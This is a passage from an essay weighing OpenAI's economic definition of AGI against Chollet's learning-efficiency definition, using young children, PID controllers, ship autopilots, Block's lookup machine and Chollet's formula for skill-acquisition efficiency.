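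A defender of the economic definition can avoid this objection by treating AGI as the name of a product that people use instead of hiring someone, as 4gravitons does. The child machine isn't such a product yet, so the definition can exclude it without a problem. But then the economic definition no longer explains what general intelligence is.

OpenAI could also weaken its definition, so that any machine that outperforms people at most paid work is AGI but other machines may be too. Young children would not be counterexamples to this version, because it implies nothing about those who can't do the work. But a machine's failure at most jobs would no longer show that it isn't AGI, and OpenAI would need another test for machines that learn well but haven't learned much yet. The thermostat example is meant to test a separate question, whether outperforming people at most paid work is sufficient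 for AGI.

Defenders of the economic definition could also count the child as a future worker, but a heap of computer parts is a potential worker too, if an engineer puts enough effort into it. The child is different because she can already learn, given only care and teaching, and she has this ability whether or not she ever works. A child with a fatal illness will never earn anything, but she is no less intelligent than her friends. A defender who counts the child because she can learn to do jobs has adopted the central idea of the learning-efficiency definition.

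The best reply is that intelligence comes in degrees and that AGI refers to the adult level. The paper *A Definition of AGI* takes a well-educated adult as its standard. If "has general intelligence" means "has as much intelligence as an adult", the second premise is false. Gopnik's account of children gives this reply some support, since young children plan badly, can't concentrate for long and are worse than adults at making useful new tools. These limits affect much more than work.

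However, this reply justifies using paid work only as a threshold. Saying that a three-year-old has less general intelligence than an adult implies that she has some. Since she does almost no paid work, general intelligence must be something other than paid work. Abilities also don't all grow together, since four-year-olds did better than undergraduates on the unusual rule. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reaches a similar view without discussing children. It defends the economic definition as a measure of what society cares about, but argues that nobody should present it as a direct measurement of cognition without further justification.

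### Adults without wages

If a woman looks after her own children for ten years and then takes a job in a nursery, her pay changes on the first day while her abilities stay the same. This is a weaker counterexample than the three-year-old, because the Charter's wording is about what a system can do, and the woman could have done the paid job all along. It mainly counts against definitions based on earnings, such as the $100 billion figure that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on.

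An adult from a foraging society is a harder case for defenders of the economic definition. Nobody there earns a wage, but hunting and gathering are economically valuable work on any sensible reading of the term. If this person moved to a modern city, he would need years of training to do most of the paid jobs there. Defenders can't say that his intelligence hasn't developed yet, because he is an adult. He lacks experience of city jobs, just as a city lawyer lacks experience of hunting. It is natural to say that either could learn the other's work, which again makes learning the important thing.

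Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue instead, in *Unsocial Intelligence*, that choosing economic value as the standard assumes that other kinds of work are worth less, a value judgment people can reasonably reject. They don't think any definition can be neutral, because calling behaviour intelligent always involves judging which behaviour is good. Their argument doesn't show that the economic definition is mistaken, but it does imply that companies should defend their choice of standard openly, as should anyone who prefers learning efficiency.

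### Definitions that exclude most humans

Some definitions set a standard that ordinary adults can't meet either. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite a test for "artificial capable intelligence" proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, now Microsoft's AI chief, which requires a system to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Very few people could do that. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) quotes Microsoft's description of AGI as the point at which AI can "match human performance at all tasks", and objects that the companies' definitions refer to "humans" as though people were all alike. If "human performance" means what the best person can do, the machine has to do physics like Einstein and also excel at everything else, which no human has ever done.

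The objection to such definitions is that people are our main example of general intelligence, so a definition that excludes almost all of them must describe something other than general intelligence. The objection also applies to OpenAI's definition, since nobody outperforms professionals at most kinds of work.

A defender can reply that a single AI system can run in millions of copies, so it makes sense to compare it with a whole workforce instead of one worker. People who worry about the dangers of AGI may also want to reserve the term for machines that can do what exceptional people do, because they make most discoveries. Both are good reasons to track a very high level of ability, but they don't make that level a requirement for general intelligence.

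If the standard were lowered to an ordinary person's abilities, more machines would count as generally intelligent, perhaps including today's. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports on a commentary in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, who argue that existing systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards" once the comparisons are fair. The three-year-old supports part of this argument, because she shows that general intelligence doesn't require an expert's skills, or even an ordinary adult's. But her lack of skills is no reason to call today's models generally intelligent, since they already have far more skills than she does. She counts as intelligent because she learns so much from a few examples and a few million words.

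## Control systems: economic output without learning

Unlike the three-year-old, a boiler thermostat does useful work all winter but learns nothing, so it can do no more in spring than it could in autumn. By itself it doesn't refute the Charter's definition, because it comes nowhere near outperforming humans at most paid work. But thousands of such machines together make a counterexample that fits the Charter's wording much better.

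### How a controller works

A control system measures a quantity with a sensor and compares it with a target. The controller uses the difference, called the error, to set an actuator, which is whatever acts on the world, such as a burner, a valve or a rudder. The sensor then measures the result, and the cycle repeats. In the simplest version, the actuator is either fully on or off. Bennett (1993), in *Development of the PID Controller*, estimates that American buyers bought more than 75,000 automatic controllers between 1925 and 1935, most of them on-off.

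Finer control usually relies on the proportional–integral–derivative rule, or PID. If *e* is the error and *u* is the signal to the actuator, the rule is

$$u = K_p\,e + K_i\int e\,dt + K_d\,\frac{de}{dt}$$

The three *K*s are fixed numbers called gains, which an engineer chooses for each installation. The proportional term reacts to the current error, the integral term accounts for past errors, and the derivative term extrapolates the error into the future (Åström and Hägglund, 2019, *Auto-tuners for PID Controllers*).

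A room has a target of 20 °C, and it is 0 °C outside. The room loses 0.1 kilowatts (kW) of heat for each degree it is warmer than outdoors, so it needs 2 kW to stay at 20 °C. If the heater uses only the proportional term, with a gain of 0.4 kW per degree, the room stays at 16 °C. The error there is 4 degrees, so the heater gives 1.6 kW, which is also what the room loses. The heater can't hold the room at 20 °C, because the error would be zero and the heater would give no heat.

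The integral term solves this by adding up the error over time, so the heat keeps rising for as long as the room is too cold. With a gain of 0.2 kW per degree-hour (one degree of error lasting one hour), the room settles when the error is zero and the accumulated total is 10 degree-hours, which supplies the whole 2 kW. If the temperature outside drops to −10 °C, the room needs 3 kW, and the total rises to 15 degree-hours, even though the device has no outdoor thermometer.

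The derivative term reduces the heater's power as the room warms toward the target. Suppose its gain is 0.2 kW for each degree per hour, the room is at 18 °C and warming by one degree an hour, and the controller has accumulated 7 degree-hours of error. The proportional term gives 0.8 kW, the integral term gives 1.4 kW, and the derivative term subtracts 0.2 kW, for a total of 2 kW. In practice, most PID controllers omit the derivative term because it is hard to extrapolate from a noisy sensor.

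The controller only does this arithmetic, but that is enough for a very wide range of jobs. Åström and Hägglund list phones, car engines, machine tools and heating among its uses, and guess that people install billions of control loops a year. In *Industry Engagement with Control Research*, Samad, Bauer and colleagues (2020) find it hard to name a modern engineered device that doesn't use control somewhere, although users rarely notice it.

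The IEEE Control Systems Society (2019), a professional body for engineers, describes the main impact of PID control as technical. Large economic gains usually require a more advanced layer that chooses the best targets for the simple controllers. In oil refining and petrochemicals, this layer is often model predictive control, which uses a mathematical model of the plant to calculate the best next moves. One supplier reported more than 1,000 installations. Such a system produces far more economic value than a thermostat, but it is just as narrow because engineers fit the model to one plant.

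### A machine at the ship's wheel

Steering a ship is paid work that takes people time to learn. Nicolas Minorsky, a Russian-born engineer, analysed it mathematically in 1922. Seafarers already knew that a good helmsman turns the rudder to correct the course, then eases it or turns it the other way before the ship swings too far. *Nicolas Minorsky and the Automatic Steering of Ships* (Bennett, 1984) recounts how Minorsky argued that this depended more on timing than on intuition, and that he could calculate the timing from the ship's inertia and its resistance to turning. He arrived at the PID rule and showed that without the integral term a steady wind would hold the ship slightly off course, much as the heater above leaves the room at 16 °C.

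Engineers of the time used the word "anticipate" for the derivative term, which made the rule sound cleverer than it was. Minorsky pointed out that such a device reacts when the ship has only just begun to turn and doesn't foresee the disturbance.

In 1923 Nicolas Minorsky tested automatic steering on the battleship *New Mexico*. According to lecture notes from Lund University, the ship at first strayed about 6 degrees from its heading. Strengthening the derivative term cut this to 2 degrees, and adding a term for the ship's angular acceleration cut it to a sixth of a degree. The crew strongly opposed the equipment, and the Navy removed it. Sperry made a commercial success of its own autopilot. In Maritime Reporter (2014), a man who had sailed with autopilots recalls that ships no longer needed a helmsman, that some captains wanted no seaman at the wheel because the autopilot used less fuel,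 and that many believed it steered better than men. This is a recollection, not a trial, but it describes employers who preferred the machine to the worker.

Engineers can use the same formula to steer ships and heat rooms, but that does not make a controller that uses it general. An autopilot attached to a boiler would be useless until an engineer connected it to a thermometer and a burner and set new gains, and no choice of gains would enable it to write the ship's log.

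### Controllers that tune themselves

Some controllers do learn a little. Åström and Hägglund describe an automatic tuner that temporarily replaces the PID rule with a simple switch. The switch pushes the process back and forth until it oscillates, and the tuner calculates suitable gains from the size and period of the oscillation. In one of their examples, a distillation column had been oscillating under badly chosen gains. Within six hours of someone pressing the tuning button, the tuner had found gains that controlled the temperature well, without further help.

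In Chollet's terms, the tuner acquired the skill of controlling that column from six hours of experience. Its priors were very large relative to what it learned. Its designers had supplied the rule, the experiment and the method for turning the results into gains, so it had only a few numbers left to find.

Adaptive controllers go further and keep adjusting their gains as they work, for instance on an aircraft that gets lighter as it burns fuel. Mathematicians had proved that such controllers were stable, but only by assuming that the designer knew certain facts about the machine, including a limit on how complicated its behaviour could be. Real machines always have some fast vibrations that the designer's model leaves out. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) showed in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that a small persistent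 disturbance, such as electrical hum in a sensor, could make the controller keep raising its gains until it set off those vibrations and the whole system became unstable. They concluded that engineers couldn't rely on the adaptive methods of the time.

Later designs limit how far the gains can drift, but a designer still chooses what kind of model the controller can fit. A technician who noticed the same hum could look for a badly shielded cable, while the adaptive controller can only change its gains, even when they aren't the problem.

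The learning-efficiency definition easily handles the borderline case of adaptive controllers because it treats intelligence as a matter of degree. An adaptive controller has a little intelligence over a tiny scope, and an ordinary thermostat has none. Someone who thinks no controller is intelligent can still agree that an adaptive one is closer to intelligence than a thermostat is.

### A collection that covers most work

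An example that tests the Charter's wording has to cover most work. Suppose an economy has 20,000 kinds of paid task, all equally valuable, and engineers build a separate narrow system for each of 12,000 of them. Some are controllers, others are ordinary programs or specially shaped tools, and each does its task better than the people who do that work. A simple dispatcher reads the code on each order and sends it to the right system. Nothing in the collection learns, yet it outperforms humans at 60% of paid tasks. The Charter's definition could include it, because the definition uses the plural "systems".

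If a customer asks for a task that none of the systems was built for, the collection can't do it unless the engineers build another system. A new employee might be worse than the collection at every task it covers and still learn the new one in two weeks.

When the engineers add system number 12,001, none of the others get better at anything. A person who knows three languages, by contrast, usually finds a fourth easier to learn. The engineers may get faster with practice, but then the engineers have learned, not the systems.

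The collection of 12,000 systems lacks general intelligence even when judged as a whole. A defender could object that no part of a brain is intelligent by itself either, which is a good reason not to judge the collection by its parts. But the parts of a brain can together learn a task that is new to all of them, while the 12,000 systems together can do only what each could already do alone.

The collection is imaginary, but people have automated a lot of work in this way. Grace (2020), in *Automated intelligence is not AI*, questions treating any technology that automates human mental work as artificial intelligence. Someone making toast over a fire has to watch the bread and judge when to move it, but a toaster holds the bread at a fixed distance from a predictable heat source for a fixed time. People clean an oven by recognizing different kinds of dirt and planning how to remove them, but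 a self-cleaning oven just gets very hot. A sculptor has to know what a rabbit looks like to carve one out of chocolate, but a mould already has the right shape.

Katja Grace argues that people use flexible intelligence for most problems because they already have it and it works for nearly everything, but that when the same problem comes up often enough, it becomes worth paying once for an inflexible device that happens to fit. Her examples show that a machine can replace human thought without thinking. But they are all tasks that hardly vary, or that a designer can keep from varying, as with the juice dispenser that works only when the glass is in the right place. Much paid work involves cases that do vary, so the examples don't show that anyone could automate 12,000 tasks out of 20,000 this way.

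### Block's machine with every answer

The philosopher Ned Block took this idea to its limit in 1981. His target was the view that a machine is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone says to it, which is a refined version of the Turing test. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, describes a machine that would meet this standard by looking up its answers. (John McCarthy had mentioned a similar idea in passing in 1956.)

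People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Block imagines a large team that lists all of them and keeps those in which one side's replies make sense. The team might choose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second line. The judge answers, and the machine searches for conversations that begin with those three lines and types the fourth. It can continue for an hour without making a senseless reply, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", since one of the programmers thought of any clever pun it makes.

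He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He doesn't think a machine's intelligence always belongs to its programmers. If engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, he says, the intelligence would be the machine's own, just as ours is our own even though our parents produced us.

Block also argues that we already judge people this way. Suppose Jones plays two grandmasters at once, taking white against one and black against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so that they are playing each other. His games are brilliant, but once we find out how he does it, we can't judge his chess ability from them.

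One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Assuming 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences and 100 sentences an hour, Block calculates that there are 10<sup>1500</sup> possible hour-long conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, since he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. That is a fair reply to a philosopher defining the concept, but it has less force against the Charter, because a company could say that its definition only has to classify machines that somebody might build. The collection is a better counterexample to the Charter, since it needs 12,000 systems rather than 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations.

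*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block in a philosophy journal, agrees that his machine isn't intelligent but argues that the reason lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. The economic definition doesn't depend on who is right. The collection fails as soon as someone gives it a task it has no system for, so nobody has to look inside it to discover what it lacks.

### Buying skill

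Chollet's phrase about "buying" skill covers all these cases, whether developers pay with built-in knowledge or with training data.

A program can solve a puzzle from an intelligence test using only built-in knowledge, if an engineer has worked out the solution and written it into the program. Chollet attributes all the intelligence involved to the engineer, and considers the program no more intelligent than the ink and paper on which somebody writes down a proof. In the 1960s a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests, and in Chollet's view the developer was the one solving them. The autopilot is similar, since Minorsky did the thinking about rudders in 1922 and the machine carries out his conclusions.

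Deep Blue is the best-known example. Its victory over Kasparov ended a long effort by researchers who had hoped that building a chess champion would teach them about human thought. Chollet writes that they had learned how to build a chess program, and that neither the program nor the knowledge applied to anything beyond similar board games.

Substituting large amounts of data for learning efficiency is harder to recognize, because the system does learn, as Chollet's lookup table does. OpenAI Five, a system that OpenAI trained to play the video game Dota 2, has some of the same weaknesses. It played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota, nearly 7,000 times as much as a person would play in twenty years at eight hours a day, and beat top human players. Yet it could play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and when OpenAI let the public play against it, players who weren't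 champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. Five is an old system, and experiments are needed to determine whether today's language models achieved their test scores in the same way.

These limits on practice explain why we can infer intelligence from skill in people. People aren't born knowing chess and don't live long enough to meet every position, so a strong player must have learned the game from a modest number of examples, using abilities that would also have helped with many other things. Both assumptions can be false for a machine, because its makers may have built in the knowledge or given it more practice than any person could have. The inference can also fail for people, as with Jones, who had a grandmaster on another board, but most chess players don't have that help.

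This gives Chollet an answer to Pamela McCorduck's complaint about the "AI effect", in which critics dismiss each new feat. A person who beat the world chess champion would be considered very bright, so it seems unfair to deny a machine the same credit. Chollet thinks the complaint confuses a process with its product. The researchers who built Deep Blue used their intelligence to produce a chess program. We don't usually have to distinguish the process from the product in a human player, because both are in the same head.

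He also claims that skill at a task doesn't demonstrate intelligence unless the task is itself to acquire skills across a broad range of tasks. Testing many tasks doesn't help if the developers know them all in advance, because they can prepare for each. The economic definition has this problem, since a list of most paid work is a long test that anyone can read beforehand.

But his exception may include a great deal of paid work. A repairer meets machines she has never seen, a consultant has to understand a new business every few months, and a research scientist is paid to find out what nobody knows yet. A machine that outperformed people at these jobs, including the unfamiliar parts, would have the ability Chollet wants to measure. The collection therefore looks more plausible when one counts separate tasks than whole jobs. Someone who holds the economic definition can use this to make it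 much more demanding, by saying that a system covers a job only if it can also handle the unexpected work that comes with it.

### Can the wording exclude the collection?

OpenAI's definition requires systems to be "highly autonomous", but this excludes a collection of gadgets only if "autonomous" means more than working without step-by-step direction. By that standard a thermostat is highly autonomous, since it can run for months without anyone touching it. OpenAI may well have meant that a system must also work out what needs doing and cope when the job changes. In that case the collection fails because it can't adapt, however much valuable work it does.

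Block's opponents could similarly define intelligence as the ability to reply sensibly without a search that grows explosively as the conversation gets longer, which would exclude his machine. He answered that this gives up the view that behavior alone determines intelligence, because it sets a condition on how the machine works inside. Likewise, a defender who makes adaptation part of autonomy can keep the Charter's wording, but has accepted that output alone isn't enough.

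Another reply is that nobody could build the collection without general intelligence. The engineers who built it do have general intelligence, but that doesn't give the collection any. If an AI system designed all 12,000 machines, the designer might be generally intelligent, and the machines would be no different from those that human engineers made. If the designer were counted as part of the system, the whole would be generally intelligent, but only because of the designer. Chollet makes a related distinction between systems that can handle situations new to themselves and systems that can also handle situations new to their developers. The collection can't handle either kind of situation.

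The reply works better as a practical point. Suppose ten engineers need two years to automate each task. The 12,000 tasks then take 240,000 years of work, or ten years for 24,000 engineers. A rich country could afford that if a fixed design could do every task, but many tasks probably can't be done that way. Nobody knows how to write down in advance everything a nurse might need to say to a frightened patient, or what a lawyer should do about a contract unlike any other. The harder it is to automate these tasks one at a time, the more likely it is that a machine that can do most work has general abilities.

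The reply that work keeps changing, so that lasting coverage requires learning, also has some merit. If 5% of the collection's tasks became obsolete each year and were replaced by new ones it couldn't do, its coverage would fall from 60% to just under 49% in four years, and it would no longer do most work unless engineers kept extending it. Block faced the same problem with his machine, which would have no information about recent events. He suggested that the programmers could either make it talk like a castaway who had missed the last twenty-five years or reprogram it from time to time. Reprogramming would also keep the collection up to date, but the engineers would be doing the adapting. However, the Charter's definition doesn't require coverage to last, so the collection would meet it on the day the engineers finished.

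These replies make paid work good evidence of general intelligence, though not sufficient for it. If a company showed that its machine outperformed professionals at 60% of paid tasks, the machine could consist of thousands of separately designed systems, but it would much more likely be able to learn many kinds of work. People could check by asking how much engineering each task had required, and whether the machine could do whole jobs or only their predictable parts. They could also give it work that didn't exist when its makers finished building it, since they couldn't have prepared a separate system for that.

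## Learning efficiency as a formula

People who rank a three-year-old above a collection of 12,000 single-purpose machines need a reason beyond intuition, and Chollet tried to supply one by writing his definition as a formula. Roughly, a learner's score on a task is how far it had to go beyond its training, divided by the relevant information it started with or took in while learning. The formula then averages these scores over many tasks. Nobody can calculate the result exactly, but the formula shows what supporters of the definition are committed to.

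### Learners and the programs they write

Chollet distinguishes a learner from the skill it acquires. Suppose someone is learning to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. In Chollet's terms, sorting mushrooms is a task. It presents a situation (a mushroom), takes a response ("edible"), and returns a score and some feedback, such as the right answer. The learner, or "intelligent system", writes a "skill program", a procedure that gives an answer for any mushroom. A skill program may have working memory, for example to track the cards played in a game, but it must run without further help from the learner.

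During training, the learner writes a skill program before it sees the next mushroom, and the program responds to that mushroom. The learner then uses the feedback to update itself and writes a new program. Chollet calls the sequence of situations, responses and feedback a curriculum. When training ends, the learner writes one last program.

In the evaluation phase, this last program sorts new mushrooms while the learner plays no part. The program's skill is the average total score it would get over endless repeats of the evaluation. Each task also has a skill threshold, θ, and a program that reaches it counts as solving the task. Whoever runs the comparison chooses θ.

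Chollet freezes the program during the evaluation phase so that he can attribute the skill to the program and the intelligence to the learner. If an algorithm trains a neural network to play a game, for example, the algorithm is the intelligent system and the finished network is only a skill program. Chollet would treat a school exam as more training without feedback, because pupils keep thinking and adapting during it. For simplicity, he also assumes that a learner starts every task with only its built-in knowledge. People carry over what they learned from earlier tasks, and he says that the framework could be extended to cover lifelong learning.

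### Measuring information

The formula measures knowledge as information, using an idea that Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed independently in the 1960s. The algorithmic complexity of a string of symbols, written H, is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the string. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the example of a trillion zeros. A tiny program can print this string by repeating one instruction, so its complexity is low. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has no such shortcut, so the shortest program that prints it has to contain more or less the whole record.

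Relative algorithmic complexity, written H(a|b), is the length of the shortest program that produces *a* given *b*. For example, the second edition of a textbook may be a thousand pages long, but a program that already has the first edition needs to contain only the changes. Skill programs are also strings, so we can use the same measure to estimate how much of a solution someone already has.

No program can calculate H for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to search through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity of more than a million bits. That is a contradiction, because no program under a million bits can print such a string. In practice, anyone who finds a program that prints a string knows that the string's complexity is at most the program's length, but generally can't rule out a shorter program.

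The logician Yuri Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, adds that no computable estimate stays within a fixed distance of H for all strings. This matters more for Chollet than for someone who only wants a rough idea of a string's complexity, because his formula subtracts one complexity from another. If two estimates are each too high by an unknown amount, their difference could be too high or too low.

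### Priors

Let *Sol* be the shortest skill program that reaches the threshold in evaluation, and let *IS*<sub>0</sub> be the learner at the start of training. Chollet defines the learner's priors as

$$P = \frac{H(Sol) - H(Sol \mid IS_0)}{H(Sol)}$$

If the solution takes 100 bits to write down, but only 70 for someone who can inspect the untrained learner, then P, the measure of the learner's priors, is 0.3. Irrelevant knowledge makes almost no difference to P, so a learner who has memorized railway timetables has nearly the same priors about mushrooms as one who hasn't. The learner doesn't have to be able to find the solution itself.

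Chollet divides what a mind is born with into reflexes, knowledge of such things as objects and numbers, and ways of learning, such as expecting the world to have causes. In a test of human-like intelligence, he would control only for the knowledge, because he considers the ways of learning to be the intelligence being tested. The formula partly does this, since a general method of learning usually contains little of the solution to any one task.

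Nobody can measure P directly in a trained neural network, because the network's knowledge is spread over billions of numbers and nobody can list all those that bear on mushrooms. Researchers can sometimes show that P is high. If a one-line prompt gets a language model to write a long program, most of that program was probably in the model already, unless the program is much simpler than it looks. But failing to find such a prompt doesn't show that P is low, because a better prompt might exist. Chollet thinks measuring prior knowledge in full is generally impractical, and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors.

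### Experience

At each step of training, the learner receives some data. Chollet counts how much shorter the missing part of the solution could become with those data, adds up the reductions, and divides by the size of the solution:

$$E = \frac{1}{H(Sol)} \sum_t \Big[ H(Sol \mid IS_t) - H(Sol \mid IS_t, data_t) \Big]$$

Here *IS*<sub>t</sub> is the learner at step *t*. The definition counts only information that is relevant to the solution and new to the learner at the time. Suppose a guide states a fact about gills three times, and the fact contains 10 bits of relevant information. A learner who remembers it the first time has had 10 bits of experience. A learner who forgets it before each repetition has had 30 bits, because the fact is new each time.

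Suppose a quick learner masters a task in ten steps and a slow learner needs a hundred steps of the same curriculum. Chollet counts all hundred steps toward E for the slow learner but only the first ten for the quick one, even if the quick one goes through the rest, so E isn't simply the amount of data a learner receives.

### Generalization difficulty

Let *TrainSol* be the shortest program that would have given the best possible responses throughout training. Generalization difficulty is

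$$GD = \frac{H(Sol \mid TrainSol, IS_0)}{H(Sol)}$$

Suppose all the brown mushrooms in training were edible and all the red ones were poisonous. The shortest program that fits the training data is "brown means edible". If some brown mushrooms in evaluation are poisonous, this program fails, and generalization difficulty (GD) is the share of the correct solution still missing, given the program and the learner's initial knowledge. If "brown means edible" is good enough in evaluation too, GD is zero.

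The paper's verbal definition of generalization difficulty (GD) conflicts with its formula. Chollet describes GD as the fraction of the solution that the training program "explained", but the formula gives the fraction left unexplained. He must have intended the formula, because he goes on to say that a task has zero GD if the simplest training program also works in evaluation. Under the verbal definition, such a task would have the highest possible GD.

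His own example of generalization uses points on a line. A learner sees that the point at −0.75 is "false" and the point at 0.15 is "true". One of the shortest programs that fit both is "true if greater than zero". But a third point, at −0.1, turns out to be "true", and this program labels it "false". A longer program that stores the first two points and copies the label of the nearer one labels it correctly, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75.

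Chollet concludes that a learner prepares for the unexpected by keeping information that has been useless so far, which makes its programs longer. He thinks this is why children study things they have no use for yet. A ten-year-old who had learned only the simplest way to get candy would be poorly prepared for later life.

H also depends on the programming language, or "reference machine", used to write the programs. Any general-purpose language can imitate any other using a translator, so changing languages changes H by at most the length of the translator, however long the string is. Chollet relies on this fact, but Gurevich shows that a bounded change in H can still change a ratio greatly. Suppose 1 bit of a 100-bit solution is unexplained, so GD is 0.01. In another language, in which every complexity is a million bits higher, GD is 1,000,001 divided by 1,000,100, which is almost 1. Changing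 only the language changes the task's rating from very easy to nearly as hard as possible.

Researchers could agree on one language with as little built-in information as possible, and Gurevich accepts that this would work in principle. The problem also shrinks as tasks get larger. If 10,000 bits of a million-bit solution are unexplained, a 1,000-bit translator can raise GD from 0.010 to about 0.011. But the agreed language is still a convention, and for short solutions it could determine which of two systems scores higher.

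### The formula and an example

Chollet combines these quantities as follows:

$$I = \underset{T \in scope}{\mathrm{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T \cdot \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \cdot \frac{GD}{P + E} \right]$$

The fraction on the right is the learner's efficiency with one curriculum, C. The sum covers every curriculum that brings the learner to the threshold, and weights each by its probability, *p*<sub>C</sub>. A learner that reaches the threshold only half the time therefore gets half the score. The formula then multiplies the sum by the threshold θ and by ω, the value the evaluator places on reaching it, and averages the results over all the tasks in the scope. A second version uses the highest skill the learner can reach on each task instead of a fixed threshold.

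In this example with invented figures, two systems learn to solve the same task equally well, and the shortest solution takes 100 bits. The value, the threshold and the probability of the curriculum are all 1, so they don't affect the result.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Priors, P | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Experience, E | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Generalization difficulty, GD | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Score, GD ÷ (P + E) | 1.25 | about 0.05 |

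A and B score the same on a test of skill, but by the formula A is about 24 times as intelligent as B on this task. Most of the gap comes from GD. If GD were 0.5 for both, B would score 0.53 and A would score only about 2.4 times as high. Priors can therefore lower a score in two ways. They increase the denominator, and they reduce GD by leaving less of the solution unexplained.

A's priors and experience contain only 40 of the 100 bits in the shortest solution. A can still solve the task because any program that reaches the threshold is enough, even if it is longer and works differently. If a learner found the shortest solution, then, barring a lucky guess, all 100 bits must have come from its priors and experience. P + E would then be at least about 1, so the learner's score on the task couldn't be much higher than 1.

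A thermostat scores zero. It leaves the factory with everything it needs to control the temperature, so P is about 1, E is zero and GD is about zero. Each of the 12,000 machines in the collection scores zero for the same reason. The collection as a whole also scores zero, because it can do every task on its list from the start, and no curriculum would bring it to the threshold on any other task. A self-tuning controller scores slightly above zero on the few processes it can learn to control.

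Nobody can calculate the three-year-old's score, but the way she learns clearly raises it. When she learns what "chromium" means from a few remarks, E is small. She can then apply the word to objects she has never seen, so GD is probably not small. Her inability to hold a job doesn't lower her score, because the formula concerns the skill a learner reaches after training. If some curriculum would make her a good dishwasher or lawyer, those tasks add to her score, although years of schooling make E larger.

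A child's score depends on when her training is taken to start. When she is asked for the "vapa", she rules out the objects whose names she knows. Those names count as priors if training starts at that moment, and as experience if it starts at birth. The choice makes little difference to P + E, but it affects GD, which depends on what the learner knew at the start. The same problem is larger for language models. One could score the whole process of training a model from nothing, or start with the finished model and score how it learns from a prompt. The second choice turns trillions of words of experience into priors, so a fair comparison with a child has to use comparable starting points for both.

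### What the formula is for

Nobody can calculate the score, so it is reasonable to ask what the mathematics adds. Gurevich likes the idea of skill-acquisition efficiency but finds the formal version unconvincing. He notes that Chollet proves no theorems with it and suggests treating algorithmic information theory as an inspiration. He also asked Leslie Valiant, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, about Chollet's definition. Valiant asked what real-world phenomenon the model corresponds to, because he doubts that any model matches the broad everyday idea of intelligence.

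Chollet offers the formula mainly as a practical tool for working out what a test must hold constant. If two systems can learn the same tasks, start with similar priors and must reach the same threshold, most of the formula cancels out, and the system that needs less experience is more intelligent. Testers can measure that experience by counting examples. ARC, the set of puzzles Chollet published with the formula, is an attempt at such a test.

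The formula commits Chollet to some things the one-sentence definition leaves open. Better teaching increases a system's measured intelligence, for example, because the score depends on which curricula the learner is likely to get. Information is also the only resource in the denominator. Chollet mentions that one could add computing power, time, energy or the risk of learning by trial and error, but he thinks information is the most useful for current research.

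### Whose tasks, and how much they count

The weight ω brings value judgments into the learning-efficiency definition. Chollet calls the value of one scope over another "entirely subjective". To measure human-like intelligence, he would give high values to tasks that matter to people and no value to tasks unrelated to human life.

The choice of weights can change which system counts as more intelligent. Suppose system X has unweighted scores of 1.0 for learning to cook and 0.2 for learning to do tax returns, while system Y scores 0.2 and 0.8. If both tasks have a weight of 1, X averages 0.6 and Y averages 0.5. If the weight for tax returns rises to 3, X averages 0.8 and Y averages 1.3. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' complaint that an economic standard rests on a value judgment therefore applies to this formula too.

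Unlike market values, ω is set in advance by an evaluator, so a task can keep its weight after machines take it over and its price falls, and unpaid cooking can count as much as a restaurant's. The weight also multiplies a measure of efficiency, so a system gains nothing from a highly valued task that it could already do at the start. An evaluator could use wages as the weights, and the formula would then measure how efficiently a system learns paid work. That would be a compromise between the two definitions, but a collection of ready-made machines would still score zero.

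Including every possible task and treating them all equally does not avoid the value judgment. This follows from the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Suppose a learner has seen the digits 0, 1, 0, 1 and has to guess the next one. Half of the sequences that start this way continue with 0 and half with 1, so if every sequence is equally likely, the learner will be right half the time whether it expects the pattern to continue or to break. The theorem shows that methods of searching for the best solution to a problem also do equally well when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. A method can do better than others only on some problems, and only by making assumptions that fit them.

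Chollet concludes that human intelligence is specialized. People are good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, probably because they evolved to navigate. When psychologists asked people for the longest route instead, they did worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. People solve two-dimensional puzzles well, three-dimensional ones less well, and four-dimensional ones hardly at all. Chollet therefore rejects "universal intelligence" as a goal and proposes measuring AI against people, on tasks that people can learn.

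The scope must be the same for every system in a comparison because the formula averages over the tasks in it. A system that learned one task very well and couldn't learn any other would get a high score if the scope were only that task. In a wider scope, each task it can't learn adds a zero and lowers the average.

### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter tried to do what Chollet considers unsound, which is to measure every possible agent on a single scale. They started with their informal definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their model, an agent (written π) acts in an environment (written μ), which sends back observations and rewards. Any goal can be expressed as rewards, much as a trainer teaches a dog a trick with treats. An agent's success in an environment, V, is the total reward it can expect, which can't exceed 1. Its universal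 intelligence is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

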